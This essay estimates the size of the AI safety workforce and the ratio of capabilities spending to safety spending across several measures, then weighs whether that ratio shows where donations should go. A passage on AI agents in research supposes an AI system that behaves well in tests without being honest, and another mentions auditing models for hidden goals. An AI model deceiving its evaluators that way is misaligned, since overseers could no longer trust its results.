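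Many of the entries are guesses. The technical list has 50 people at Britain's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. When a reader asked why the company figures were so low, McAleese explained that they covered teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. They left out the possibly large number of employees who do some safety work alongside other tasks. Apart Research appears on the list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

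Readers said McAleese's count was too high in some places and too low in others. McAleese had counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks. An academic argued that undercounting was a much bigger problem, because many university researchers work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation or using the label. The academic also suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at American centres for "responsible AI". McAleese agreed that the figure was the number of people at AI safety organisations, used as a stand-in for the size of the field.

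The two counts make the field's growth look faster than it was. In 2022 McAleese's table had 20 technical organisations, but the 2025 list includes nearly 40 that existed by the end of 2022. Some of their researchers may have been among the 80 additional people in the earlier count, but others were probably missing from it. The non-technical total grew fivefold partly because the earlier count included only researchers, while the new list also included campaigners, such as 20 people at Pause AI, and officials, such as 50 at the European AI Office. Some of this growth was real, since the European AI Office did not exist in 2022.

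McAleese's 2022 model forecast 484 technical researchers for 2025, while the new list has 620. The model assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from zero at its founding to its current size. This is a convenient way to estimate growth without yearly records, but it can't show an organisation shrinking or hiring most of its staff in a single year.

### Is it a thousand or a few thousand?

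80,000 Hours has repeated McAleese's figure of 1,100 in several places, with different meanings. In its profile on loss of control, it compares the 1,100 with its estimate of "about 300" for 2022, which Hilton had already revised to 400. Using the old estimate makes the field look nearly four times as large as it was in 2022, while the revised one would make it look less than three times as large.

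*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, from 80,000 Hours' career guide, puts the number of people doing research on AI alignment and control at about 1,000. Its footnote cites McAleese's figure of 1,100, but nearly half of those people work on governance, advocacy and similar subjects, so the matching figure would be about 600. The guide also estimates that only tens of people focus on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power, so a total for the whole field may not show how few people work on a particular problem.

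Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, gives the higher estimate, that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can compete with humans at almost all mental work. Qureshi thinks 1,100 may be too low because it covers only organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misaligned AI alone. Todd bases this on knowing the organisations in the field. 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from an experienced forecaster but had not published them when Todd wrote.

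The higher figure is plausible because McAleese left out many academics and company employees. But nobody has published a list or calculation to support it, so a reader can't tell whether "a few thousand" means 2,000 or 5,000.

To show that even this figure is small, Qureshi notes that the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and that the World Health Organization has more than 8,000. These are total staff, including accountants and fundraisers. A like-for-like AI figure would include support staff too, and Hilton roughly guessed that there were twice as many of them as direct workers. The comparison still shows that the AI figure is small, because the charity is only one of many environmental organisations.

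### Safety staff at the leading companies

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson called this a rough estimate. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, it was based on about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

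That is far more than McAleese had counted six months earlier. Across both lists, McAleese had 105 people at the first three companies and no entry for xAI, whose safety team Mentat puts at two or three people. Replacing the 105 with Olson's 373 would raise the 2025 total from 1,100 to nearly 1,400. Hiring may explain part of the difference, but different definitions of "safety" probably explain more. According to the summary, the column did not define the word, which could cover alignment research, attempts to make a model misbehave before release, enforcement of rules against abusive users, and policy work. Only some of this work is aimed at existential risk.

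The comparison with 11,000 is also awkward because that number includes everyone the companies employ. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's advertised vacancies and 28% of OpenAI's. Vacancies show where a company is growing and may not match its current workforce. But if 30% of the 11,000 worked in sales, safety staff would make up 4.8% of the rest. Leaving out lawyers, recruiters and office managers would raise the share further. So 3.4% is a fair estimate of the share of their workforce that the companies assign to safety, but it understates safety's share of their research.

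### Who are the 100,000 AI researchers?

The figure of 100,000 for AI capabilities workers goes back at least to 2022, when Todd used it in a Twitter thread to argue that AI safety was not yet crowded. Todd estimated that more than 100,000 people worked on capabilities, and that there were about ten safety groups with about ten researchers each. Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same figure the following year, and Suleyman gave a similar one, "tens of thousands", but none of the three based their number on a census.

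McAleese thought 100,000 was far too high, arguing that only people who advance the state of the art should count as capabilities researchers. 80,000 Hours now counts a similarly narrow group, and its career guide puts the number of human researchers working on frontier AI at "probably under 10,000". The guide doesn't show how that figure was reached either.

| Comparison | Safety side | Other side | Others per safety worker |
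|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, 2022 | 100 researchers | More than 100,000 AI researchers | More than 1,000 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2023 | 300 researchers | 100,000 machine learning researchers | About 330 |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | About 1,000 alignment and control researchers | Under 10,000 frontier researchers | Under 10 |
| Olson, 2026 | 373 safety staff at four companies | More than 10,600 other staff | At least 28 |

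From the first row to the third, the ratio falls by a factor of about 100. A factor of ten comes from the higher number of safety researchers. Part of that increase reflects better counting, since McAleese found 300 technical researchers in the same year that Todd estimated 100. The other factor of ten comes entirely from counting only frontier researchers instead of all AI researchers, not from a fall in the number of people working on AI between 2022 and 2026.

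The choice between the two groups depends on the argument. Frontier researchers are the better comparison for someone worried that a few companies will build dangerous systems before anyone can control them. The larger group is more useful to someone recruiting for the field, because it shows how many people have skills they could apply to safety.

### Safety's share of AI papers

Papers are easier to count than people because databases list them. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, classified publications in a database of hundreds of millions of articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned AI safety, or 2% of all AI research. Annual output more than quadrupled over the period. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used a similar range of 1–3% in *Managing extreme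 AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024).

ETO defined safety much more broadly than the people who counted staff. Its clusters of safety papers include research on fair algorithms, gender bias and explaining a model's decisions. Thirty thousand articles in six years is 5,000 a year. The 400 people in the 2022 headcounts would each have had to write more than twelve a year to produce them all, so most must have come from people whom Hilton and McAleese did not count.

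The same figures imply about 1.5 million AI articles in six years, or 250,000 a year. Even with many people writing several papers each, that probably means well over 100,000 authors. Todd's figure may therefore be too low for all AI researchers, although it is too high for those at the frontier.

The share also varied between countries. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that safety made up 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 but only 1% of Chinese ones. ETO's *AI safety*, a page of statistics for 2019 to 2024, shows Chinese output growing by 365% and American output by 66%, though the United States still had more articles in total (11,829 to China's 6,772). These counts understate China's output because they leave out papers published only in Chinese, and they also leave out research that companies keep private.

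The number of safety papers grew especially quickly in 2023, but ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that they remained a very small part of AI research. A newer study, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety accounted for 9 of 2,701 papers in 2019 (0.3%), 101 of 6,619 in 2023 (1.5%) and 370 of 8,905 in 2024 (4.2%). By 2026 the share was more than 25 times its 2019 level, or above 8%.

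An AI classifier sorted these papers according to written instructions, so the share depends on how well it recognised safety research. The largest category was interpretability, which has commercial uses as well as safety ones. Some of the growth may come from researchers describing familiar work as safety once the subject became popular, but the increase is so large that relabelling probably doesn't explain all of it. The 2% figure is out of date in 2026 because its data end in 2022, and the share at the leading conferences is now about four times as high.

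### When AI does part of the research

A headcount measures effort reasonably well if people do nearly all the work and each does roughly the same amount. But people in a field have never contributed quite equally. By a rule of thumb called Price's law, half the contributions to a field come from the square root of the number of contributors, which would be 20 people in a field of 400.

The first condition is now failing as well, because AI agents write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of their research. According to the 80,000 Hours career guide, if AI could match a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of engineers working on AI research. That would enlarge the workforce of under 10,000 people more than a hundredfold, but the increase would not appear in a headcount.

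AI agents can affect the ratio as well as the totals. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, and agents double each safety researcher's output but multiply each capabilities researcher's output by five. The ratio of people stays at ten to one, but the ratio of work done rises to 25 to one. If safety researchers had better agents, or more of them, the ratio of work could fall below ten to one.

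80,000 Hours points out that chips used for safety research can't be used at the same time to make AI more capable. A company could double its safety team and still reduce safety's share of its research effort if it gave nearly all its new chips to AI agents working on capabilities. As agents do more of the research, safety's share of computing will therefore be a better measure of a company's priorities than safety's share of staff.

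People still have to choose what to study and check the results, and safety teams may find this work harder to hand over to AI agents than other researchers do. An AI system that has learned to give answers its trainers like may behave well in tests without being honest. A team that uses such a system to study AI deception can't accept its findings without checking them, so the number of people able to do this may limit how much useful work the agents can add.

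## What counts as capabilities spending, and how has the gap changed?

In 2026 capabilities spending is about 400 times safety spending if measured by the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, or roughly 25 to 40 times if measured by the research budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic. The absolute gap is far larger than it was in the 2010s. It is harder to tell whether the ratio has risen or fallen, partly because writers often use one measure for an early year and another for a later one.

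The ratios below use safety spending totals of $6.6 million for 2016, up to $50 million for 2020, $111 million for 2024, $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals mostly leave out safety teams inside AI companies.

### Investment in AI start-ups

Comparisons often start with the $5 billion that investors put into AI start-ups in 2016. In *Funding of AI Research*, AI Impacts took the figure from CB Insights, which tracks deals in young companies, and warned that it had not checked the data. The money bought shares in more than 550 companies, and investment had been growing by around 50% a year.

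Much of this money had little to do with making AI more capable, because CB Insights included companies that only used AI in their business. The largest deal was Volkswagen's $300 million investment in Gett, a ride-hailing company that used AI to decide where to send its cars. Another company on the list helped people search a database of wines.

The count also left out a great deal of real AI research because it covered only investment in start-ups. It excluded government money and whatever Google and Facebook spent on their own laboratories. AI Impacts noted on the same page that the Pentagon intended to request $12–15 billion for AI weapon technology in its 2017 budget, more than twice the start-up total.

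CB Insights widened its definition of an AI company during 2016. The older definition covered start-ups that mainly developed AI technology, and CB Insights (2016) used it to find $83 million of investment in the first quarter. Under the wider definition, it counted nearly $1.5 billion by the middle of June, and the biggest deals of the previous year included $325 million for Avant, a company that makes personal loans. Four quarters at $83 million would come to $332 million, about 50 times the safety spending of 2016, while the $5 billion figure is about 760 times that spending. Investment may have sped up later in the year, but most of the difference probably comes from the change in definition.

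Granted AI, a website about research grants, reports that investors put $300 billion into start-ups worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, including $242 billion into AI companies, and that 65% of the $300 billion went to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the driverless-taxi company Waymo. In May, Anthropic raised another $65 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors. AI companies have therefore raised at least $307 billion in 2026, or 166 times the expected safety spending, not counting any other deals after March. They would have to raise about $1.4 trillion over the year to bring the ratio back to 760 to one, so on this measure it has almost certainly fallen.

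Investment also differs from spending, because a company can keep the money. Anthropic raised $95 billion from private investors in the first half of 2026. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Sacra. Much of the year's investment had therefore not yet paid for any research.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend on research

A company's research budget is closer to what most readers imagine when they hear that the world spends more on making AI powerful than on making it safe. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, about $19 billion of it on research and development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Nearly $6 billion of the rest went on sales and marketing. The journalist Ed Zitron provided the numbers and the Financial Times independently confirmed them, according to The Decoder's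 *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year*.

Anthropic was a much smaller company than OpenAI in 2025. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's costs for the year at $9.7 billion, based on a December report of the company's projections. About $4.1 billion of that was for computing to train models, and $2.7 billion was for computing to run them for customers. The breakdown does not separate researchers' pay from other costs. Adding the $4.1 billion to OpenAI's $19 billion gives about $23 billion, or 41 times the safety total for 2025.

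Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than Merck, Pfizer or Eli Lilly, according to R&D World. Its total bill for computing and infrastructure in that period was about $8.9 billion, so at least $800 million of the research money went on something else, presumably mostly pay. Doubling the research figure gives $19.5 billion for 2026, which is probably too low because the computing bill for the third quarter alone was larger than the bill for the whole first half.

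Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That covers running ChatGPT as well as research. If all of it went to research, the two companies would together spend about $70 billion, or 38 times the expected safety total. If half of it did, they would spend 24 times that total.

These budgets leave out Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories, so including them would raise the ratio. They also count some safety work as capabilities spending, because a company's research budget normally includes its safety researchers. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had spent $200 million on safety teams in 2025, counting that money as safety spending instead would cut the ratio from 41 to 30.

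A much narrower definition would count only the cost of training the models that a company releases. Epoch AI estimated this for OpenAI in 2024. Journalists had seen investor documents that listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models and $1 billion for research computing, which was spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, so it doubled the research computing figure to $2 billion and added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion for research and development. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

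Epoch AI found that only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, basic research and producing artificial training data. The $500 million is a rough estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Using all the low values gives $130 million for that model, and using all the high ones gives $1.2 billion.

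The ratio for a single year depends strongly on what counts as capabilities spending. Safety grants totaled $111 million in 2024. OpenAI spent about 4.5 times that amount on final training runs and 45 times that amount on research computing. The four big technology companies' capital spending that year, roughly $250 billion, was about 2,250 times the safety total.

Public research budgets give low ratios as well. AI Impacts lists a 2016 budget of $195 million for the division of the US National Science Foundation that covers AI and two other subjects. If a third of that went to AI, as an earlier analysis had assumed, the foundation spent about $65 million on AI that year, ten times what the safety field spent. According to Granted AI, the whole federal government spent $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 financial year, about six times the safety total. The two figures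 cover different agencies, so they don't show that the gap narrowed.

### Data centres, chips and Amazon's warehouses

Capital spending gives the largest numbers, and writers now usually use it to show how big the AI boom is. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up what the four companies plan to spend each year. The actual figures for 2025 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), an earlier instalment on the same website.

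| Company | Spent in 2025 | Planned for 2026 (as of October) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $134.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $91.5 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $72.2 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | $416.4 billion | $720–740 billion |

The plans are fairly firm, because the companies had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. Other tallies for 2025 come to about $410 billion. The difference probably comes from how each tally counts leased equipment. R&D World's *Data Infrastructure* points out that companies define capital spending differently. To avoid this problem, Epoch AI builds its own series from detailed entries in company filings, adding new finance leases to cash payments for property and equipment.

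Amazon's total also includes warehouses and robots for its retail business. Its cloud-computing business, AWS, accounted for $96.5 billion in 2025, or 72% of the company's capital spending, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS's share was only 65%. Removing the $38 billion that Amazon spent outside AWS in 2025 would lower the four companies' total to $378 billion and the ratio from 736 to 668. The other three companies spend overwhelmingly on data centres, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), so warehouses make only a small difference to the result.

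A much larger problem is that most of the computing in those data centres isn't used for AI research. Businesses rent it to run websites and store records, and the owners use it for search, advertising and video. Even the chips designed for AI are mostly used for purposes other than building the most advanced models. Epoch AI concluded that the five frontier developers with the most computing together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. Those developers also use some of their computing to answer customers' questions. In 2025, this made up about 40% of the total computing Anthropic used for training and serving customers.

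Data centres also last for many years. Google told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went to data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. If the other companies split their money the same way, and the average building lasts 20 years, about 13% of what they buy wears out each year. For everything the four companies bought from 2024 to 2026, that comes to about $176 billion a year, or 95 times the expected safety spending in 2026. This leaves out older equipment that is still running.

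The three measures overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. If an investor gave Anthropic a billion dollars, and Anthropic spent it on training a model in a data centre built by Google, the investment would count as start-up funding, the rent as research spending, and Google's construction costs as capital spending, although much of it is the same money.

### A ratio that seems to have halved

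The figures writers most often have to hand suggest that capabilities spending has fallen relative to safety spending, while the absolute gap has grown. In 2016, start-up investment of $5 billion was about 760 times the $6.6 million spent on safety. In 2025, capital spending of $416 billion was about 735 times safety spending, and in 2026 it is about 400 times. The absolute gap went from $5 billion to $416 billion and then to about $730 billion, nearly 150 times its original size.

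The arithmetic is correct, but these numbers don't form a trend. The 2016 figure counts what investors paid for shares in companies such as Gett, while the later figures count what four established companies paid for buildings and machines. None of the four was a start-up in 2016, so the first number left out their capital spending, and the near match between 760 and 735 is a coincidence.

Capital spending can be compared consistently across years, though the early figures are less reliable. The chart website Voronoi puts the four companies' total at $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020. Its 2024 figure is $224 billion, about a tenth less than the $250 billion calculated from Fitzgerald's figures, so its numbers are probably good enough for a rough ratio.

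| Year | Capital spending of the four companies | Safety spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $23.8 billion | $3.3 million | 7,300 to 1 |
| 2020 | $94 billion | $10–50 million | 1,900 to 1, up to 9,400 to 1 |
| 2024 | $250 billion | $111 million | 2,250 to 1 |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $566 million | 735 to 1 |
| 2026 (planned) | $730 billion | $1.85 billion | 395 to 1 |

On this measure, the absolute gap grew about thirtyfold between 2015 and 2026, while the ratio fell to about an eighteenth of its 2015 level. The hundredfold estimate of the gap's growth is higher partly because it starts from a smaller kind of spending.

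The fall in the ratio is much less certain than it looks in the table, because people counted safety spending more broadly in later years. The steepest drop, from 2,250 to 735 in a single year, is largely due to this broader counting. If we count the same funders in both years, safety giving was about $245 million in 2024 and $453 million in 2025, and the ratio fell only from 1,020 to 920. The longer trend is also uncertain. If the true safety total in 2015 was ten times the published one, and only half of the money expected for 2026 reaches researchers that year, the ratio was about 730 in 2015 and is about 790 now.

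The purpose of the spending has also changed. In 2015 the companies were mostly building ordinary data centres and warehouses, but by 2026 AI was the main reason for their spending. No one has published AI's share of the 2015 total. If all capital spending in 2026 is counted as AI, the 395-to-one ratio would be unchanged since 2015 if the companies spent $1.3 billion on AI that year, or about 5% of their capital spending. If the share was higher, the ratio has fallen, and if it was lower, the ratio has risen. Both are plausible, since in 2015 the companies already used machine learning widely for search, advertising and recommendations but needed far less specialised equipment for it than in 2026.

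Lifetime totals aren't affected by money moving from one year to the next. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' lifetime capital spending at more than $2 trillion. Manifund's database had tracked $3.5 billion of AI safety funding by November 2026, which gives a ratio of at least 570 to one.

The 2026 ratio still looks better than it should, because the safety total includes grants that donors have promised over several years, whereas capital spending mostly counts equipment that the companies have already received. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had also committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, roughly half of it due before 2031 and nearly all the rest by 2045. Google's commitments for future purchases came to $924 billion. These sums don't belong in a yearly ratio, because they built up over more than one year and partly overlap, since Anthropic rents computing from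 Google. But a writer who counts a three-year safety grant in full should at least mention these commitments.

### Safety funding against the companies' computing bills

A better comparison is possible for the years since 2024, because figures now exist for the companies that build the most advanced models. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

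Safety funding has also grown quickly, though not always as fast as capabilities spending. For the same funders, it rose by about 85% from 2024 to 2025. In Manifund's table, it more than triples from 2025 to 2026 if donors carry out their plans, which would make a sixfold increase in two years. The table below compares this with the growth in each kind of capabilities spending over the same period, using Epoch AI's yearly growth rates for the two AI companies.

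| Capabilities spending | Growth, 2024 to 2026 | Effect on its ratio to safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four companies | 3 times | Roughly halved |
| OpenAI's computing | 9 times | Rose by about half |
| Anthropic's computing | 16 times | Nearly tripled |

Over these two years, safety spending grew faster than spending by the technology industry as a whole, but slower than spending by the frontier AI companies. It fell behind those companies mainly in 2025. In 2026, donors' planned spending has grown slightly faster than OpenAI's computing bill and slightly slower than Anthropic's. Some of the growth in computing comes from serving more customers, which doesn't make AI more capable, though the income from those customers pays for the next round of research.

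As with staff numbers, spending by the frontier companies is the better comparison for someone worried about losing control of AI, but only the wider measure has figures going back a decade.

The gap is likely to widen again in 2027. Amazon, Google and Meta have said they will spend more, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely for the four companies. Safety funding would then have to reach about $2.5 billion to keep the ratio at its 2026 level, and even so the absolute gap would grow by roughly $270 billion.

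### Is it really 1,000 to one, or 10,000 to one?

People often repeat round ratios without saying what they compare. One traceable example is in Lee's *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter that asks policymakers to spend more on alignment. The letter mainly compares the American military's $800 billion budget with a worldwide safety total of $100 million, a ratio of 8,000 to 1. In a supporting argument, Lee writes that capabilities spending is "1000x greater" than alignment spending.

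Lee's own figures allow a much higher ratio. The letter puts capabilities funding at $200 billion to more than $600 billion and safety funding at $100–200 million. Dividing the lowest capabilities figure by the highest safety figure gives 1,000 to one, and dividing the highest by the lowest gives 6,000 to one. The safety range comes from McAleese's overview, but Lee cites no source for the capabilities range and doesn't explain what it includes. Given its size, it probably covers capital spending or something equally broad.

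For capital spending, a ratio of 1,000 to one was fair in 2024, when the actual ratio was between 1,020 and 2,250, depending on the total used for safety spending. The 1,000 to one figure was slightly too high by 2025 and is about two and a half times too high in 2026. It can still be right if safety is defined more narrowly. Coefficient Giving gave $157 million for technical safety research in 2025. If other donors had brought the total to $300 million, capital spending would have been about 1,400 times as large.

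The same 1,000-to-one ratio is far too high for research budgets. OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed to spend $566 billion on research in 2025, about 25 times what they did spend, to reach it. It is therefore wrong to write that AI companies spend a thousand dollars on making their models more powerful for every dollar that anyone spends on safety, although a nearly identical sentence about capital spending is accurate.

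No published calculation behind the ratio of 10,000 to one has turned up. The closest match is 2020, when the four companies' capital spending was 9,400 times the bottom of Toby Ord's range for safety spending, but only 1,900 times the top. A large part of that capital spending went on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. For the ratio to be true in 2026, either capabilities spending would have to be $18.5 trillion, about a sixth of the world's economic output, or safety spending would have to be below $73 million, less than half of what Coefficient Giving alone gave for technical research in 2025.

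## Does a lopsided ratio show where the next dollar should go?

A lopsided ratio doesn't show where the next dollar should go, because it contains no information about what that dollar would buy. It can be part of an argument for giving more to AI safety, but the other parts are harder to establish.

The difference came up on the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025. The host, Jacob Haimes, suggested that charitable spending on AI safety might be reasonable because it was "so minimal" compared with what technology companies spend on AI. Haimes later put safety funding for 2024 at about $180 million and private investment in AI at $150 billion, more than 800 times as much. His guest, the philosopher David Thorstad, replied that effective altruists care about what an additional dollar would achieve. They were moving money away from programmes that save a life for about $5,000, so he thought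 they had "a pretty high bar" to meet.

At that price, $100 million would save about 20,000 lives. For a donor who counts only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the next $100 million for AI safety would do as much good if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about one in 400,000. A donor who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction. Capabilities spending matters to either donor only if it changes how much $100 million for safety would lower that chance.

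### The premises behind the inference

Written out in full, the argument from low spending runs like this:

1. The world spends little on AI safety.
2. When people spend little on a problem, good opportunities remain, so the next dollar achieves more than it would on a similar problem with more funding.
3. Harm from advanced AI is a large problem, and money can help to prevent it.
4. Other funders have stayed away for bad reasons, such as indifference to future generations, and not because they know the work is unpromising.

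Therefore, the next dollar for AI safety would do a great deal of good.

A comparison with ice cream or data centres supports only the first premise, and only loosely. The argument requires spending to be small compared with the useful work that still needs funding. A field could receive a thousandth of what companies spend on data centres and still have more money than good projects to spend it on.

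### If the next dollar is worth k/x

The second premise has a standard mathematical form. 80,000 Hours writes its three factors as fractions:

good per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The last factor is neglectedness. In a field that spends x dollars a year, one more dollar is an increase of 1/x, so a smaller budget gives a higher score.

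The equation is true by definition, because its middle terms cancel, so it can't show that small fields are better places for money. If the first few million dollars in a field achieve almost nothing, perhaps because researchers need expensive equipment before they can start, the second factor is low and offsets the high score for neglectedness.

The equation becomes a prediction if every doubling of resources brings the same amount of progress. Progress then grows with the logarithm of spending x, and the next dollar is worth k/x, where k depends on the size of the problem and how easily money can reduce it. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically".

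Owen Cotton-Barratt explains why many fields might follow this pattern. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, and all the solutions are equally useful. If researchers start with the cheapest, the first ten solutions cost $10 million, the next ten cost $100 million and the last ten cost $1 billion, so each batch does as much good as the one before it but costs ten times as much.

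Logarithmic returns require problems that vary widely in difficulty, with no strong link between how hard a problem is and how much its solution is worth. They also require that no single discovery matters far more than the rest, which may be false for AI safety. There is some evidence for the pattern in other fields. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line while the resources for developing them grew exponentially, as we would expect if returns were logarithmic.

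On this absolute view, only the amount spent on safety matters. Safety spending rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, so the next dollar is worth about 280 times less than in 2016, whatever companies spend on capabilities. On 80,000 Hours' scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, the field's neglectedness score has fallen by almost five points.

The size of the fall depends heavily on the assumptions. Returns may diminish more slowly in a young field. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. The spending totals are also uncertain, so the corrected totals in the table multiply the 2016 figure by ten and halve the 2026 one.

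| Returns to spending | Fall in the value of the next dollar, published totals | Fall with corrected totals |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 280-fold | 14-fold |
| Square root | 17-fold | 4-fold |

All four results assume that k stayed the same. It has probably risen, because researchers can now test their ideas on powerful AI systems that didn't exist in 2016. But k would have to be 280 times as large to cancel the fall in the top left of the table, and nobody has shown an improvement of that size.

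### If safety has to keep pace with capabilities

Other writers think safety research has to keep pace with AI development. On this view, a safety budget that would have been ample for the AI systems of 2016 could be far too small for those of 2026.

Joe Carlsmith's simple 2025 model compares a developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built, with its "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave full of toxic slime, with a heat lamp that melts the slime and a weak torch for finding it. The explorers are safe as long as they don't walk faster than they can clear the way.

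The idea was already around when the early books on AI risk appeared. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) warned that fast development could produce extremely powerful tools before society had learned to use them well. In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, Tegmark (2016) described a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. He thought wisdom was behind but had gained "significant momentum" in 2015.

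On the relative view, safety researchers may be no closer to keeping up, even though a decade of rapid growth has given them far more money. With the same corrections to the safety totals, the ratio of capital spending to safety spending is about the same as in 2015.

An unchanged ratio doesn't mean that the next dollar is worth as much as it was a decade ago. Suppose that safety depends only on the ratio, and that capabilities and safety spending had grown equally fast since 2016. Improving the ratio by 1% would have cost $66,000 in 2016 and would cost $18.5 million in 2026. If both improvements are worth the same, a dollar does about 1/280 as much good in 2026 as it did in 2016, which is the same decline as on the absolute view with logarithmic returns.

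The two views differ more on how much of the job is done. On the absolute view, safety spending has doubled about eight times since 2016, and each doubling has brought new progress. On the relative view, that progress has only offset the growth in danger, and a field that stops growing will fall behind. The relative view is a good reason for a government to make safety budgets rise with the industry's, but it isn't a reason for a donor to choose AI safety over malaria, or the reverse.

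A dollar could be worth much more if safety work fell just short of what a new system required, because a little more work might prevent a disaster. If the shortfall were enormous, the same dollar might achieve nothing. A ratio of budgets can't distinguish these cases, because Carlsmith's model compares what developers can build with what they can make safe, and neither is measured in dollars.

A ratio also changes by the same amount whether capabilities spending halves or safety spending doubles. The two changes have different effects in Li Gan's model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), where a leading AI company divides its computing power between customers, capabilities research and safety research during 18 months of very rapid progress. In the model, the danger rises as AI becomes more capable, and safety knowledge reduces all later danger. Moving computing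 power from capabilities research to safety reduces the danger 25% more than moving the same amount from customers, because it also slows development and gives researchers more time.

How fast the company learns about safety depends on the share of computing that safety research gets, so buying more computers without changing the share doesn't help. This makes the model a version of the relative view, but returns still diminish steeply. Raising the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, partly because Gan assumes that half of the learning at the 5% level needs no dedicated computing.

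In the main scenario, moving computing from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The starting figures are assumptions, and Gan presents the results as their consequences, not as forecasts.

### What evidence would decide between the views?

The most useful evidence would show whether safety knowledge keeps its value as AI improves. If methods developed for 2024 models still find hidden faults in 2026 models, knowledge accumulates and total spending matters. If each generation of models requires new methods, researchers must keep repeating their work and the relative view is closer to the truth.

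The answer may depend on the kind of research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much safety research consists of evaluating risks, for example by testing models for dangerous capabilities or auditing them for hidden goals. A test result for one model is weak evidence about the next, so this work has to grow with the number and power of new models. A mathematical proof or a general method for reading a model's internal workings might stay useful for much longer.

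Researchers could also check whether results depend on the amount of safety work or on its share of the total. The share matters more if a fixed amount of computing spent on safety makes one generation of models much safer but barely affects the next, and the amount matters more if it helps both equally.

Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that "nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard." Gan examines whether regulators could promise to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a fixed limit without delaying AI by more than a year. In the paper's scenario, safety knowledge would have to make the final model 57 times less dangerous. That reduction is possible only if safety research is at least a little over half as productive as Gan assumes, and no existing evidence can show whether it is.

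### What ice cream can and can't prove

Comparisons with trivial goods have a different problem, which is that ice cream and safety research don't compete for one shared budget and people have different reasons to pay for them. Safety from AI is a public good, which protects people whether or not they paid for it, so private spending on it is usually too low even when everyone agrees that it is valuable. Spending less on safety research than on ice cream therefore doesn't mean that people care more about ice cream than about survival.

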